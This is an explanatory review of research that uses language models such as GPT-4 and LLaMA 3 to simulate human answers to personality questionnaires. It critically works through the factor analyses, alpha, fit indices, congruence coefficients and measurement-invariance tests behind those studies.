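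Simulated responses can easily show a clean five-component structure even when the correlations between traits are wrong. Ten items, two per trait, have 45 correlations, and only five of these are between items that measure the same trait. If those five are strong and the other forty are clearly weaker, the analysis returns five clean components, even if the forty have the wrong size or sign. A researcher who reported only the loadings would conclude that GPT-4 had reproduced human personality structure and would miss the errors in the table.

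### Realistic and cinematic personas

De Winter and colleagues wondered whether the personas were the problem, since simply asking for personas may not produce ordinary people. Their examples included a graphic designer, a software engineer and a yoga instructor. They therefore generated four more sets of 2,000 personas. The first request asked for "REALISTIC" people with realistic names, and the second also asked for realistic personality descriptions. The third added Big Five terminology. The fourth asked for "CINEMATIC" personas, and GPT-4 generated characters such as Indiana Jones and Ellen Ripley.

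Asking for realism changed little. The average loading on an item's own trait was 0.90 and 0.89 for the two realistic sets, and the correlations between traits stayed roughly the same, including their errors. Big Five terminology raised the average loading to 0.94. The film characters had the clearest structure, with an average loading of 0.95.

Part of the reason is that film characters differ from one another more than ordinary people do. The standard deviation of Machiavellianism rose from 3.35 in the original set to 9.98, and that of psychopathy from 2.48 to 10.19. Large differences, such as those between heroes and villains, are easier to distinguish from noise. The correlations between traits also moved further from those of the original set. The least realistic personas therefore produced the clearest factor structure, which means that a clearer structure is not evidence of a more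 realistic sample.

De Winter and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might have repeated stereotyped answers without considering the persona, because the BFI-10 is on the internet and GPT-4 could recite it. They thought this was unlikely to be a major problem, since extraversion and sensation seeking, for example, were measured in separate prompts, so a correlation between them could arise only through the persona. GPT-4 also reversed the correlation between extraversion and conscientiousness, which it would be unlikely to do if it were reproducing published correlations from memory. The researchers still recommended repeating the study with questionnaires that have never been online.

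They also questioned whether simulations should aim to reproduce human correlations. People consider how their questionnaire answers will make them look, and some psychologists attribute much of the correlation between the Big Five to this habit. The correlations also differ between self-ratings and ratings by acquaintances. The simulated correlations might therefore give a "purer" picture of how the traits are connected, though the researchers admit that they have not yet defined "purer".

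The objection has some merit for the weak correlations among the Big Five, particularly because the prompt asked GPT-4 to rate someone else, while most of the human figures came from self-ratings. It is harder to accept for extraversion and psychopathy, where response habits would have to hide a correlation of 0.50 completely. The simulated correlations also depended on which personas GPT-4 had invented, so there was no single set, free of response habits, to prefer over the human one. A researcher who wants to know how a human sample will answer also needs the simulation to reproduce those habits.

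De Winter and colleagues thought simulated personas were most promising for trying out new questionnaires before giving them to people. Their study, which used five sets of personas and five questionnaires, took about half a million prompts, several days and $1,500.

### Repeating the study behind HEXACO

A ten-item questionnaire has the Big Five built into it, because its designers chose two items for each trait. Lexical studies impose less structure on the data. Researchers ask people how well each of many adjectives describes them, and see which words group together. In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Lewis Goldberg published an analysis of 310 people's self-ratings on 1,710 English adjectives. It yielded six factors similar to those found in other languages, and it underlies the HEXACO model.

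HEXACO adds a sixth trait to the Big Five and also changes two of the original five. The personality psychologist Saucier explains that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are much the same in both models, but HEXACO's agreeableness factor also includes content from emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. Emotionality roughly replaces neuroticism and includes sentimentality as well as anxiety.

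Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026), in *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, repeated the study with 310 simulated respondents. They used GPT-4, although the paper appeared in October 2026. For each respondent, they gave the model an occupation and had it complete a biography with a name, an age, hobbies, two good points and one bad one. They matched the mix of occupations to the 2021 census for England and Wales. GPT-4 then rated each adjective in character, on a nine-point scale from "Extremely Inaccurate" to "Extremely Accurate", and explained every rating. This produced more than half a million answers.

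The researchers excluded seven adjectives (adulterous, flammable, homicidal, illiterate, lewd, murderous and sadistic) because all 310 respondents rated each one identically. They suspect that safety training led GPT-4 to avoid most of these words. They also excluded an eighth, an old word for "stingy" that resembles a racial slur, because a content filter had blocked most of the answers.

Six factors accounted for 19.7 per cent of the total variation in the simulated ratings and 20.2 per cent in the human ones. The two sets of ratings were therefore about equally concentrated in a few dimensions, though not necessarily the same ones.

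The highest loading was 0.91 in the simulated data and 0.66 in the human data. Mercer and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency in the simulated respondents than in people, and count it as a limitation. The method may also have contributed to the difference. The 2004 study reported a rotation (the step that makes factors easier to interpret) that keeps the factors uncorrelated, while the repeat used one that allows them to correlate, which can produce loadings above 1.

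Only three of the six factors clearly resembled HEXACO traits, and all three were reversed, representing dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness. The other three contrasted unconventional with strait-laced people, forceful with mild people, and plain country people with sophisticated intellectuals. No factor corresponded to emotionality or conscientiousness.

Factors with matching themes still had mostly different adjectives. The researchers compared each factor's thirty strongest adjectives with the lists published in 2004, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical lists with identical weights). The highest score was 0.15, for disagreeableness. Dishonesty and introversion each scored 0.08.

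### How alpha can be negative

Cronbach's alpha was above 0.9 for the three factors that matched HEXACO traits and below zero for the other three. A negative alpha looks like a sign of chaotic answers, and Mercer and colleagues attribute it to problematic groupings of adjectives. The lists of adjectives suggest a more mundane explanation. The 2025 preprint of *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* gives the thirty strongest for each factor, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the loading:

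| Factor | Resembles | Plus | Minus | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Honesty-humility, reversed | 25 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Introversion | Extraversion, reversed | 28 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Disagreeableness | Agreeableness, reversed | 25 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Unconventionality | Openness, weakly | 17 | 13 | −0.20 |
| Dominance | No clear match | 13 | 17 | −0.47 |
| Provincial | Openness, weakly | 15 | 15 | −0.42 |

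Alpha depends on the average correlation between items. In a factor that contrasts "unscholarly" with "brainy", someone who accepts one word will reject the other, so the two correlate negatively even though both measure the same thing. Suppose a factor has fifteen adjectives at each end. Any two from the same end correlate at 0.3, and any two from opposite ends at −0.3. There are 210 pairs of the first kind and 225 of the second, so the average correlation is slightly below zero, at about −0.01. For thirty items this gives

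$$\alpha = \frac{30 \times (-0.0103)}{1 + 29 \times (-0.0103)} \approx -0.44$$

which is close to the value for the provincial factor. If the researcher first flips the ratings of the fifteen adjectives at one end, every correlation becomes 0.3 and alpha rises to 0.93. This is the usual treatment of reverse-keyed items, which, as Heckman (2022) notes, make up between seven and ten of the sixteen items for each trait in the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire.

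Mercer and colleagues do not describe reverse-scoring any adjectives, and the table shows the pattern expected if they did not. Alpha is high where nearly all the adjectives describe the same end of a trait and negative where about half describe each end. If no adjectives were reverse-scored, the negative values result from the scoring and are little evidence of whether the simulated respondents answered consistently.

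This affects the rest of the analysis because the researchers used the average alpha to decide how many factors to keep. They compared solutions with five to twelve factors and chose ten, which had the highest average, 0.73. This rule favours factors whose adjectives happen to lie at one end, whether or not those factors describe the data best.

### Seven factors and ten factors

The seven-factor solution came closer to HEXACO than the six-factor one, with all six human themes present in some form. Four factors were reversed versions of honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, one was emotionality, and one was a lack of intellect (intellect is part of openness). The seventh factor contrasted bold and adventurous people with soft-spoken and leisurely ones, whereas in the human study it had been religiosity.

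In the ten-factor solution, some broad human traits split into narrower factors. Emotionality split into sentimentality, anxiety and a third factor that was little more than gender, with "womanly" and "feminine" at one end and "gentlemanlike" and "masculine" at the other. Openness split into a scholarly factor and an artistic one, and a further factor ran from heroic to sedate. Mercer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 organises personality by associations between words in its training text, which differ from the way traits go together in people.

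The researchers used a program that measures how similar words are in meaning. They found that the adjectives within each of the ten factors were as closely related (0.498) as those within the human factors (0.497), and much more so than adjectives picked at random (0.363). They took this as evidence that the factors are meaningful, but the same result would be expected if GPT-4 had merely given similar ratings to similar words. A program could find such groups from the words alone, without any personas.

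The simulated respondents usually distinguished between opposite traits. Mercer and colleagues scored 342 pairs, such as "kind" and "unkind", for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and 83 per cent of the pairs scored at least 0.75.

Among the exceptions, nearly all the male personas rejected both "ladylike" and "unladylike", and nearly all the female personas rejected both "manly" and "unmanly". Many personas accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" because GPT-4 interpreted both words in a flattering way, the first as open to new ideas and the second as steadfast. Personas with longer biographies tended to be more consistent.

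### Other models and other biographies

To see whether the personalities belonged to the biographies or to GPT-4, Mercer and colleagues gave the same 310 biographies the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire, using four models. They correlated each respondent's questionnaire scores with GPT-4's adjective ratings for that respondent, using the factor closest to each trait. Ignoring sign, since most of the factors were reversed, the correlations were:

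| Trait | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Emotionality | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Openness | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Adjective ratings from Claude, which has a different developer, agreed with GPT-4's almost as closely as GPT-4's agreed with each other. The agreement between Microsoft's Phi-4 and GPT-4 is weaker evidence because, according to Mercer and colleagues, Phi-4 was distilled from GPT-4, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output. Ratings from Llama 3.2, a very small model with three billion parameters, barely agreed with GPT-4's.

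Capable models evidently make similar inferences from the same biography. This makes the profiles stable but doesn't show that they are humanlike, since the models may share the same stereotypes. Mercer and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied heavily on stereotypes. For example, it tended to make software engineers introverted, and its healthcare workers often failed to mention experiences of the Covid-19 pandemic.

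The biographies had a large effect. The researchers repeated the whole study with a second population, whose occupations GPT-4 had chosen. It chose only 83 different occupations, and the respondents included 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 15 graphic designers. In this population, the researchers had to drop 44 adjectives, including "dishonest", "deceitful" and "untrustworthy", because every respondent gave the same answer.

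Introversion, lack of conscientiousness and lack of scholarly interests reappeared in this group, but no honesty factor did. Mercer and colleagues attributed this to the bad point in each biography. GPT-4 had given the second population mild faults, such as poor time management or difficulty balancing work and life. The researchers had ensured a broader range of faults in the census-based population, whose biographies included a kind and patient pet carer with "a manipulative side". Dishonesty was the first of the six factors in that group, and "manipulative" was one of its strongest adjectives. Whether GPT-4's respondents showed honesty-humility, the trait that distinguishes HEXACO from the Big Five, therefore depended largely on the content of one line in their biographies.

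## Item-by-item comparisons with human personality questionnaires

Those studies relied on published findings about people. A more demanding test collects human and simulated answers to the same long questionnaire and compares them item by item. The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Not Yet*, a 2024 preprint by Pengda Wang, Zou and colleagues, who concluded that language models could not yet replace people in research on psychological tests.

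The comparisons used two questionnaires with five-point answer scales. The 60-item BFI-2 measures the Big Five and divides each trait into three narrower facets. Extraversion, for example, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level, with four items for each. The HEXACO-100 has six traits with four facets each. The human answers to the BFI-2 came from 1,559 people on a recruitment website, and those to the HEXACO-100 came from 7,204 people in an earlier study, including students and firefighters.

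The simulated answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3, with the temperature at zero. In early trials, prompts containing demographic facts, job titles or celebrity names had made most models' answers too alike. The researchers therefore used two other kinds of persona, which gave six samples of about 300 for each questionnaire:

- *Descriptions*: five short sentences in the first person, from the collection that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. One persona sleeps late, always wears the same boots and listens to metal.
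- *Adjectives*: five of the trait adjectives from the same team's other experiments, all with the same qualifier, such as "very". All five belonged to one trait, so the model had to guess the rest of the personality.

The personas did not correspond to the people in the human samples, so some of the differences in averages may be differences between populations, like those we would expect between firefighters and office workers.

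### Averages and standard deviations

The table shows the results for the BFI-2. The first three columns of figures give the typical gap between simulated and human averages, in points on the five-point scale. The last three give the correlation between simulated and human standard deviations across items. A high correlation would mean that the items on which people's answers vary most also tend to be those on which the simulated answers vary most.

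| Sample | Gap in averages: items | Facets | Traits | Correlation of standard deviations: items | Facets | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, descriptions | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, adjectives | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4, descriptions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4, adjectives | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.54 | −0.74 | −0.82 |
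| LLaMA 3, descriptions | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 3, adjectives | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.26 | −0.59 | −0.65 |

In every sample, the averages come closer to the human ones as they include more items, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, LLaMA 3 with descriptions scored 4.23 after reversal on "tends to be lazy", which counts against conscientiousness, compared with 3.62 for people. On "is systematic, likes to keep things in order", it scored 2.46, compared with 3.96. The first error makes the simulated respondents too conscientious and the second makes them not conscientious enough, so the two partly offset each other in the trait average.

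Both errors arose because LLaMA 3 disagreed with the statement more than people did. It also disagreed more than people did with the opposing statements "is outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be quiet". This looks like the tendency that Meyer and colleagues found in models without a persona, which favoured one end of the scale. Reverse-keyed items cancel this tendency in the trait averages, but the individual answers remain wrong.

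GPT-4 with descriptions instead varied too little across items. Its averages on the first thirty items of the BFI-2 ranged from 2.87 to 3.78, while the human averages ranged from 2.26 to 4.62. People overwhelmingly describe themselves as respectful (4.62), but GPT-4's personas were close to neutral (3.34). GPT-4 seems to have chosen the middle of the scale when the persona gave it no relevant information. A taste for metal music and late mornings, for example, is little evidence of how respectful someone is.

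The standard deviations match less well. Each trait-level correlation is calculated from only five numbers, so even −0.92 is weak evidence. Each item-level correlation is calculated from sixty, and none is above 0.02. For the HEXACO-100, the item-level correlations range from −0.36 to 0.24. Test designers want items that people answer differently, so a designer who relied on these simulated answers would often keep the wrong items.

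One likely reason for the negative correlations is that nearly everyone claims to be respectful, so human answers vary little. The adjective prompts spread personas evenly over nine levels from one extreme of a trait to the other, so they include many more rude and cold people than a human sample would. Pengda Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the even spread with a bell-shaped distribution.

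They also tested whether a simple statistical classifier could tell simulated from human respondents. Guessing would be right half the time. On the BFI-2, the classifier correctly classified 97 per cent of respondents when the simulated ones came from GPT-4 with descriptions, but only 64 or 65 per cent when they came from LLaMA 3. The lower figure does not show that LLaMA 3's answers are a good substitute for human ones, because the classifier added up weighted answers to single items, so it could detect wrong averages but not wrong relations between items.

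### Model fit

Those relations are the subject of confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items belong together. A computer then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Model fit describes how close the reproduction is. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(n-1)}}$$

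Here $\chi^2$ grows with the gap between the observed and reproduced correlations, *n* is the number of respondents, and *df* is the number of correlations and variances minus the number of parameters estimated. For conscientiousness in the LLaMA 3 sample with adjectives, $\chi^2$ was 1,503, *df* was 51 and *n* was 297, which gives an RMSEA of 0.31. Psychologists usually want 0.08 or less. A second measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), measures how much better the model fits than one in which all items are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

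For the BFI-2 as a whole, the researchers specified five traits, each with its three facet scores:

| Respondents | CFI | RMSEA | Lowest congruence with human loadings | Average size of correlations between traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.85 | 0.12 | – | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5, descriptions | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5, adjectives | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, descriptions | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
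| GPT-4, adjectives | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 3, descriptions | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 3, adjectives | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Even the human answers missed the usual standards for fit, which is common for long personality questionnaires, so the human row is a fairer benchmark than those standards. Five of the six simulated samples fit clearly worse than the human sample. The exception, GPT-3.5 with descriptions, fit slightly better, but its individual items were poor. Cronbach's alpha was 0.29 for its four assertiveness items and 0.23 for its four intellectual curiosity items, compared with 0.81 and 0.75 among people.

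On the HEXACO-100, every simulated sample fitted worse than the human one, and the fitting procedure found no solution for GPT-4 with descriptions. Pengda Wang and colleagues suspect that models have seen less text about HEXACO than about the Big Five. The adjectives, which describe the Big Five, may also have contributed to the worse fit.

A good fit can also be misleading. Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 demographic descriptions of 1,000 people from a British survey and had it answer an older Big Five questionnaire. Most of the loadings were below 0.50, so the items had little in common with the traits they were supposed to measure. Yet the RMSEA was 0.06, the same as for the human answers. Statisticians call this the reliability paradox. Even a bad factor model can have a low RMSEA when the items barely correlate, because there is little correlation to reproduce. An index that works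 much like the CFI showed the poor fit, at 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for people. The analysis failed for GPT-4, most likely because the traits were too strongly related to separate.

### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings of the same items in two groups:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the loading of item *i* in one group and $y_i$ its loading in the other. By a common rule, a value above 0.95 means the factors are practically the same, and 0.85 to 0.94 means they are fairly similar. Every trait in every simulated BFI-2 sample had a value above 0.95. The worst-fitting sample, LLaMA 3 with adjectives, had values of 0.99 or 1.00 for every trait.

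The formula explains how this is possible. Suppose the three facets of a trait have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among people and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in a simulated sample. All the simulated loadings are weaker, and the strongest human facet has become the weakest simulated one. The coefficient is

$$\varphi = \frac{0.24 + 0.35 + 0.24}{\sqrt{1.49 \times 0.50}} \approx 0.96$$

which still passes. Multiplying all the loadings in one group by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, and a few positive loadings of similar size are often enough for a high value. In the five-trait model, each coefficient compared only three pairs of loadings. The coefficient also ignores the correlations between traits, which model fit takes into account.

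Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) addressed this weakness in *Plausible but Not Valid*, an earlier study based on the same 263 Lithuanian employees as their work on eleven recent models. They repeatedly shuffled the items of a 17-item work engagement questionnaire and recalculated the coefficient each time to see what values would arise by chance. For 10 of 37 models, the real coefficient was no higher than the shuffled ones.

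Negative coefficients can be less serious than they look, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. For the facet of trust, GPT-3.5 with descriptions had a congruence of −0.84 with the human loadings. This need not mean that trusting personas answered like suspicious people, because the factor also had negative correlations with compassion and respectfulness. Reversing it makes all three signs agree with the human ones and gives a congruence of 0.84, just below the threshold for fair similarity.

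The low congruence for emotionality on the HEXACO-100 is harder to dismiss. It was between 0.72 and 0.79 in three of the five samples that produced a solution, while no other trait's congruence fell below 0.96. Mercer and colleagues also found no emotionality factor in their six-factor solution, so GPT-4 and its contemporaries seem to have reproduced this trait particularly poorly.

### Blurred traits and overly clean ones

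The last column of the table shows the clearest distortion. The average correlation between traits, ignoring sign, is 0.28 among people and 0.35 to 0.62 in the simulated samples. On the HEXACO-100, it is 0.16 among people and 0.19 to 0.42 in the simulated samples. These higher correlations mean that the simulated traits are less distinct than the human ones, although *Not Yet* describes them as "more distinct".

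The increase was modest with descriptions, but with adjectives some relations between traits became hardly recognisable. Agreeableness and openness correlate at 0.20 among people, but at 0.78 in the LLaMA 3 sample with adjectives.

A study with the opposite result helps to explain this. In the first experiment of *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Yilei Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the Big Five profiles of real people and had it answer in their place. The simulated answers were more consistent than the human ones and separated the factors more clearly. The simulated scores also agreed closely with people's own, as expected when the prompt contains their profiles.

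The prompts in the two studies gave different amounts of information about the other traits. A full profile describes separately how sociable, careful, kind, anxious and curious a person is, so the model can answer each item from the relevant part of the prompt. An adjective prompt that describes someone as extremely cold and rude doesn't indicate whether that person is tidy or enjoys art. If the model falls back on a general impression of good or bad character, all five traits rise and fall together. Real traits overlap somewhat, so human answers lie between fully separate traits and traits that all move together. So neither result shows how GPT-4 "organises" personality independently of the prompt.

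In a second simulation, Yilei Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 played its roles less reliably as the roles became more complex. Adding demographic facts changed how well some simulated traits matched the human scores, but improved the simulated scores' predictions of the people's other characteristics.

When the prompt doesn't mention personality, a model's answers may fail to reproduce even the direction of the relations. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian university students with two samples of 150 from GPT-4 Turbo, using a questionnaire with two items per Big Five trait. The prompt for the first sample asked for the answers of an Italian university student, and the prompt for the second also gave age, sex, subject, housing and employment.

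The added facts widened the spread of the answers, though not to the human level. They did not bring the correlations between traits closer to the human ones. Carpi and De Vincenzo calculated how closely the ten correlations between the five traits in each simulated sample followed those in the human sample. The result was 0.37 for the general student and 0.08 for the detailed personas. In the detailed sample, several correlations had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism.

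With only ten pairs of numbers, the difference between 0.37 and 0.08 could easily be chance, so the study does not establish that personas make matters worse. But neither result is close to a match. By the same measure, the correlations that Pengda Wang and colleagues published for LLaMA 3 with adjectives would score 0.93. Those correlations are far too strong, but they have the right signs, and the measure does not depend on their overall size. The failure in the Italian study is therefore more basic. The paper suggests that the model answers from associations with individual cues in the prompt and has no lasting personality to connect its answers.

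### Socially desirable answers

Socially desirable responding is the habit of giving flattering answers about oneself. To measure it, Pengda Wang and colleagues used ratings from 142 human resources professionals, who scored the desirability of each BFI-2 item on a seven-point scale. For each additional point of desirability, the average answer rose by 0.46 points among humans, 0.47 for LLaMA 3 with descriptions, 0.37 for GPT-3.5 with descriptions, and only 0.12 to 0.26 for the other four samples. The pattern was the same on the HEXACO-100. The researchers concluded that social desirability generally affects people more than the models.

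The personas could have produced much of this difference. The adjective prompts have the model play roughly as many unpleasant people as pleasant ones, which pulls the averages towards the middle. The sample will therefore seem modest even if the model answers too favourably for every persona that has not been assigned a fault. GPT-4 with descriptions answered near the middle without such instructions.

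The models' tendency to flatter the people they simulate is easier to see with demographic prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made the 1,000 British personas in the study by Petrov and colleagues agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, calm and open, so they were least accurate for people who had described themselves less favourably. The researchers suspect that this comes from the training that makes commercial chatbots friendly. Carpi and De Vincenzo's simulated students were also more agreeable, extraverted and open than the real ones, but less conscientious.

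Another questionnaire measures the tendency directly. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues, 2025) used a short version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no items. Six of them form a "Lie" scale, which detects people who present themselves too favourably, typically by denying small faults that almost everyone has. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 826 Spanish students, matching the proportions of ages and sexes in a real sample, and answered the questionnaire for each of them.

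The students simulated by GPT-4o gave the flattering answer to almost every Lie scale item. In Spanish, where a lower score is more flattering, they averaged 0.61 out of 6, compared with 3.29 for the real students. In the five other languages tested, where a higher score is more flattering, the simulated averages were between 5.83 and 5.96. Alpha for the Spanish Lie scale was only 0.13, which is unsurprising because items that nearly everyone answers alike cannot correlate strongly.

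Extraversion showed the opposite distortion, with simulated scores more spread out than human ones (standard deviations of 2.67 and 1.83). If every simulated student had scored either 0 or 6, with the same average of 2.21, the standard deviation would have been 2.89, so most of them must have scored as complete introverts or complete extraverts. Alpha was 0.97, which would suggest excellent measurement in a human sample but here reflects simulated students answering all six items in the same direction. A model that exaggerates hints in the persona can therefore produce too much variance.

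The language of the questionnaire also affected the scores. With identical personas, average extraversion ranged from 2.21 in Spanish to 3.25 in Turkish, while the real Spanish students averaged 4.56. In all six languages, the simulation did reproduce the familiar finding that women score higher than men on neuroticism.

Newer models still describe themselves favourably by default. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 answered a Big Five questionnaire without a persona. It averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. GPT-3.5 had scored 4.06 and 1.96 on the same traits. These are the models' own answers, but they show the bias that simulated respondents start with on any trait missing from their persona descriptions.

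### Newer models and richer personas

Pengda Wang and colleagues thought larger and newer models were already closer to people, and expected the gap to close as models improved. But in their own results, GPT-4 with descriptions had larger errors in its BFI-2 averages than GPT-3.5 did, and the classifier recognised it more often.

Evidence on recent models comes mainly from questionnaires on subjects other than personality. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A simulated employee's answers varied less than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. A simple classifier separated every simulated sample from the human one almost perfectly.

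To see how such data would affect a study, the researchers fitted prediction models to simulated employees and tested them on real employees whose data had not been used in the fitting. On average, these models predicted worse than giving everyone the average score, whereas models fitted to human data explained 28 per cent of the variation. The researchers also tested seven routes by which one attitude might influence another through a third. On four of them, the simulated data showed a significant effect where the human data showed none.

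*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in attitudes when it used Gemini and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. The simulated respondents' answers to 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people's answers. Extra correlation between traits also reduces the number of independent dimensions.

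Fuller personas are an obvious remedy. Pengda Wang and colleagues compared their short descriptions to flat characters in fiction, who have only one or two prominent traits, and recommended giving models enough detail to portray more complex ones. A follow-up, *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025), proposes interviews designed to draw out what a person says about personality.

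But making personas longer does not help by itself. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added education, decision style and background to personas that initially gave only age and gender. They measured how far apart the personas were in a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes while answering. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell by nearly 60 per cent with the added details. In tests of marketing predictions, personas with only age and gender were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

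The study measured internal distances rather than questionnaire scores, and its tasks concerned opinions, moral choices, websites and advertising. Still, the result fits the contrast between the two Wang teams' findings. A persona improves the answers to a personality item when it contains information about the trait the item measures, and further facts about work or education may only lead the model to stereotype.

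### Measurement invariance

Even if simulated and human respondents have the same average score, the score may not mean the same thing in both groups. Measurement invariance is the requirement that a questionnaire work alike in the groups a researcher wants to compare. The usual test starts from a simple equation for the answer to item *i*:

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the respondent's level of the trait and $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the trait does not explain. The test has four levels, each stricter than the last:

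- *Configural*: the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- *Metric*: the loadings are also equal, so a rise in the trait changes the answers by the same amount.
- *Scalar*: the intercepts are also equal, so a person and a simulated respondent with the same level of the trait should give the same answer on average.
- *Residual*: the unexplained variation is also equal.

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four questionnaires in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, with about 300 British people and 300 respondents simulated by GPT-4o-mini for each. The prompts gave age and gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. A level passed if the CFI, a measure of model fit, fell by no more than about 0.01.

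| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | No | No | No | No |
| Confidence with digital technology | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anxiety about AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers took the first two questionnaires from earlier human studies. They built the other two by choosing items through factor analysis of simulated answers, and recruited people only afterwards. They suggest that the second pair did better because a language model reads items in a standard way that carries over to new groups. Another possible explanation is that the comparison reused the simulated answers from which they had chosen the items, so the questionnaires were bound to fit that half of the data.

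The human data were new, however, and the structure derived from GPT-4o-mini fitted them reasonably well. This supports using simulated respondents to draft a questionnaire. It does not make simulated and human scores interchangeable, because scalar invariance allows two groups to differ in the level and spread of the trait. The spread of scores differed significantly on every subscale of all four questionnaires.

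None of the four measures personality. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried a similar check on their workplace questionnaires but dropped it because the models of the shorter scales did not reliably reach a solution. On the BFI-2, the comparison would be hard to pass at the configural level, since the five-trait model fits most of the simulated samples badly and the human sample only moderately well.

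## Predicting questionnaire answers from the wording of the items

Researchers who only want to know how the answers to different items will correlate may not need to simulate anyone. It is clear without a survey that people who strongly agree with "Today is Monday" will also agree with "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used this example in *Predicting Survey Responses* to introduce their semantic theory of survey response, which holds that the meanings of the items largely determine how the answers correlate. Similarly, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". *Culture Blind Leadership Research* points out that the theory predicts relations between items, not how high people score on them, so it can't be used to estimate how many employees like their work.

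Arnulf and colleagues tried the idea on surveys about leadership, motivation and work, using older text algorithms to estimate how similar the items were in meaning. One of these algorithms was trained on newspaper articles and press releases. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) report in *semanticfa* that similarity of wording accounted for 47 to 79 per cent of the variation in the correlations between people's answers in three samples. These figures are somewhat inflated because they were calculated on the same data the researchers used to fit their regressions. On a Big Five questionnaire, the method predicted almost nothing. Arnulf and colleagues had partly expected this, since people who write personality tests sometimes avoid items that paraphrase one another.

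The lexical hypothesis, that people coin words for the traits that matter most to them, gives a reason to expect more from text. But it concerns only which traits have names. Predicting correlations between traits from text also requires the assumption that people write about traits in ways that reflect how they correlate.

On the lexical view, text predicts human answers because it records something true about people, whereas on the semantic view, survey results may partly reflect the meanings of the survey's own words. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) warns that similar wording can make two scales correlate even if they measure different things. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, goes further and would require evidence from outside the questionnaire before accepting such a scale as a measure of a psychological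 state.

Accuracy alone cannot settle this dispute, and cases where wording and answers diverge are more informative. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. These symptoms probably occur together for bodily reasons, even though people describe them differently.

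### From sentences to correlations

Current methods turn each item into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \,\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

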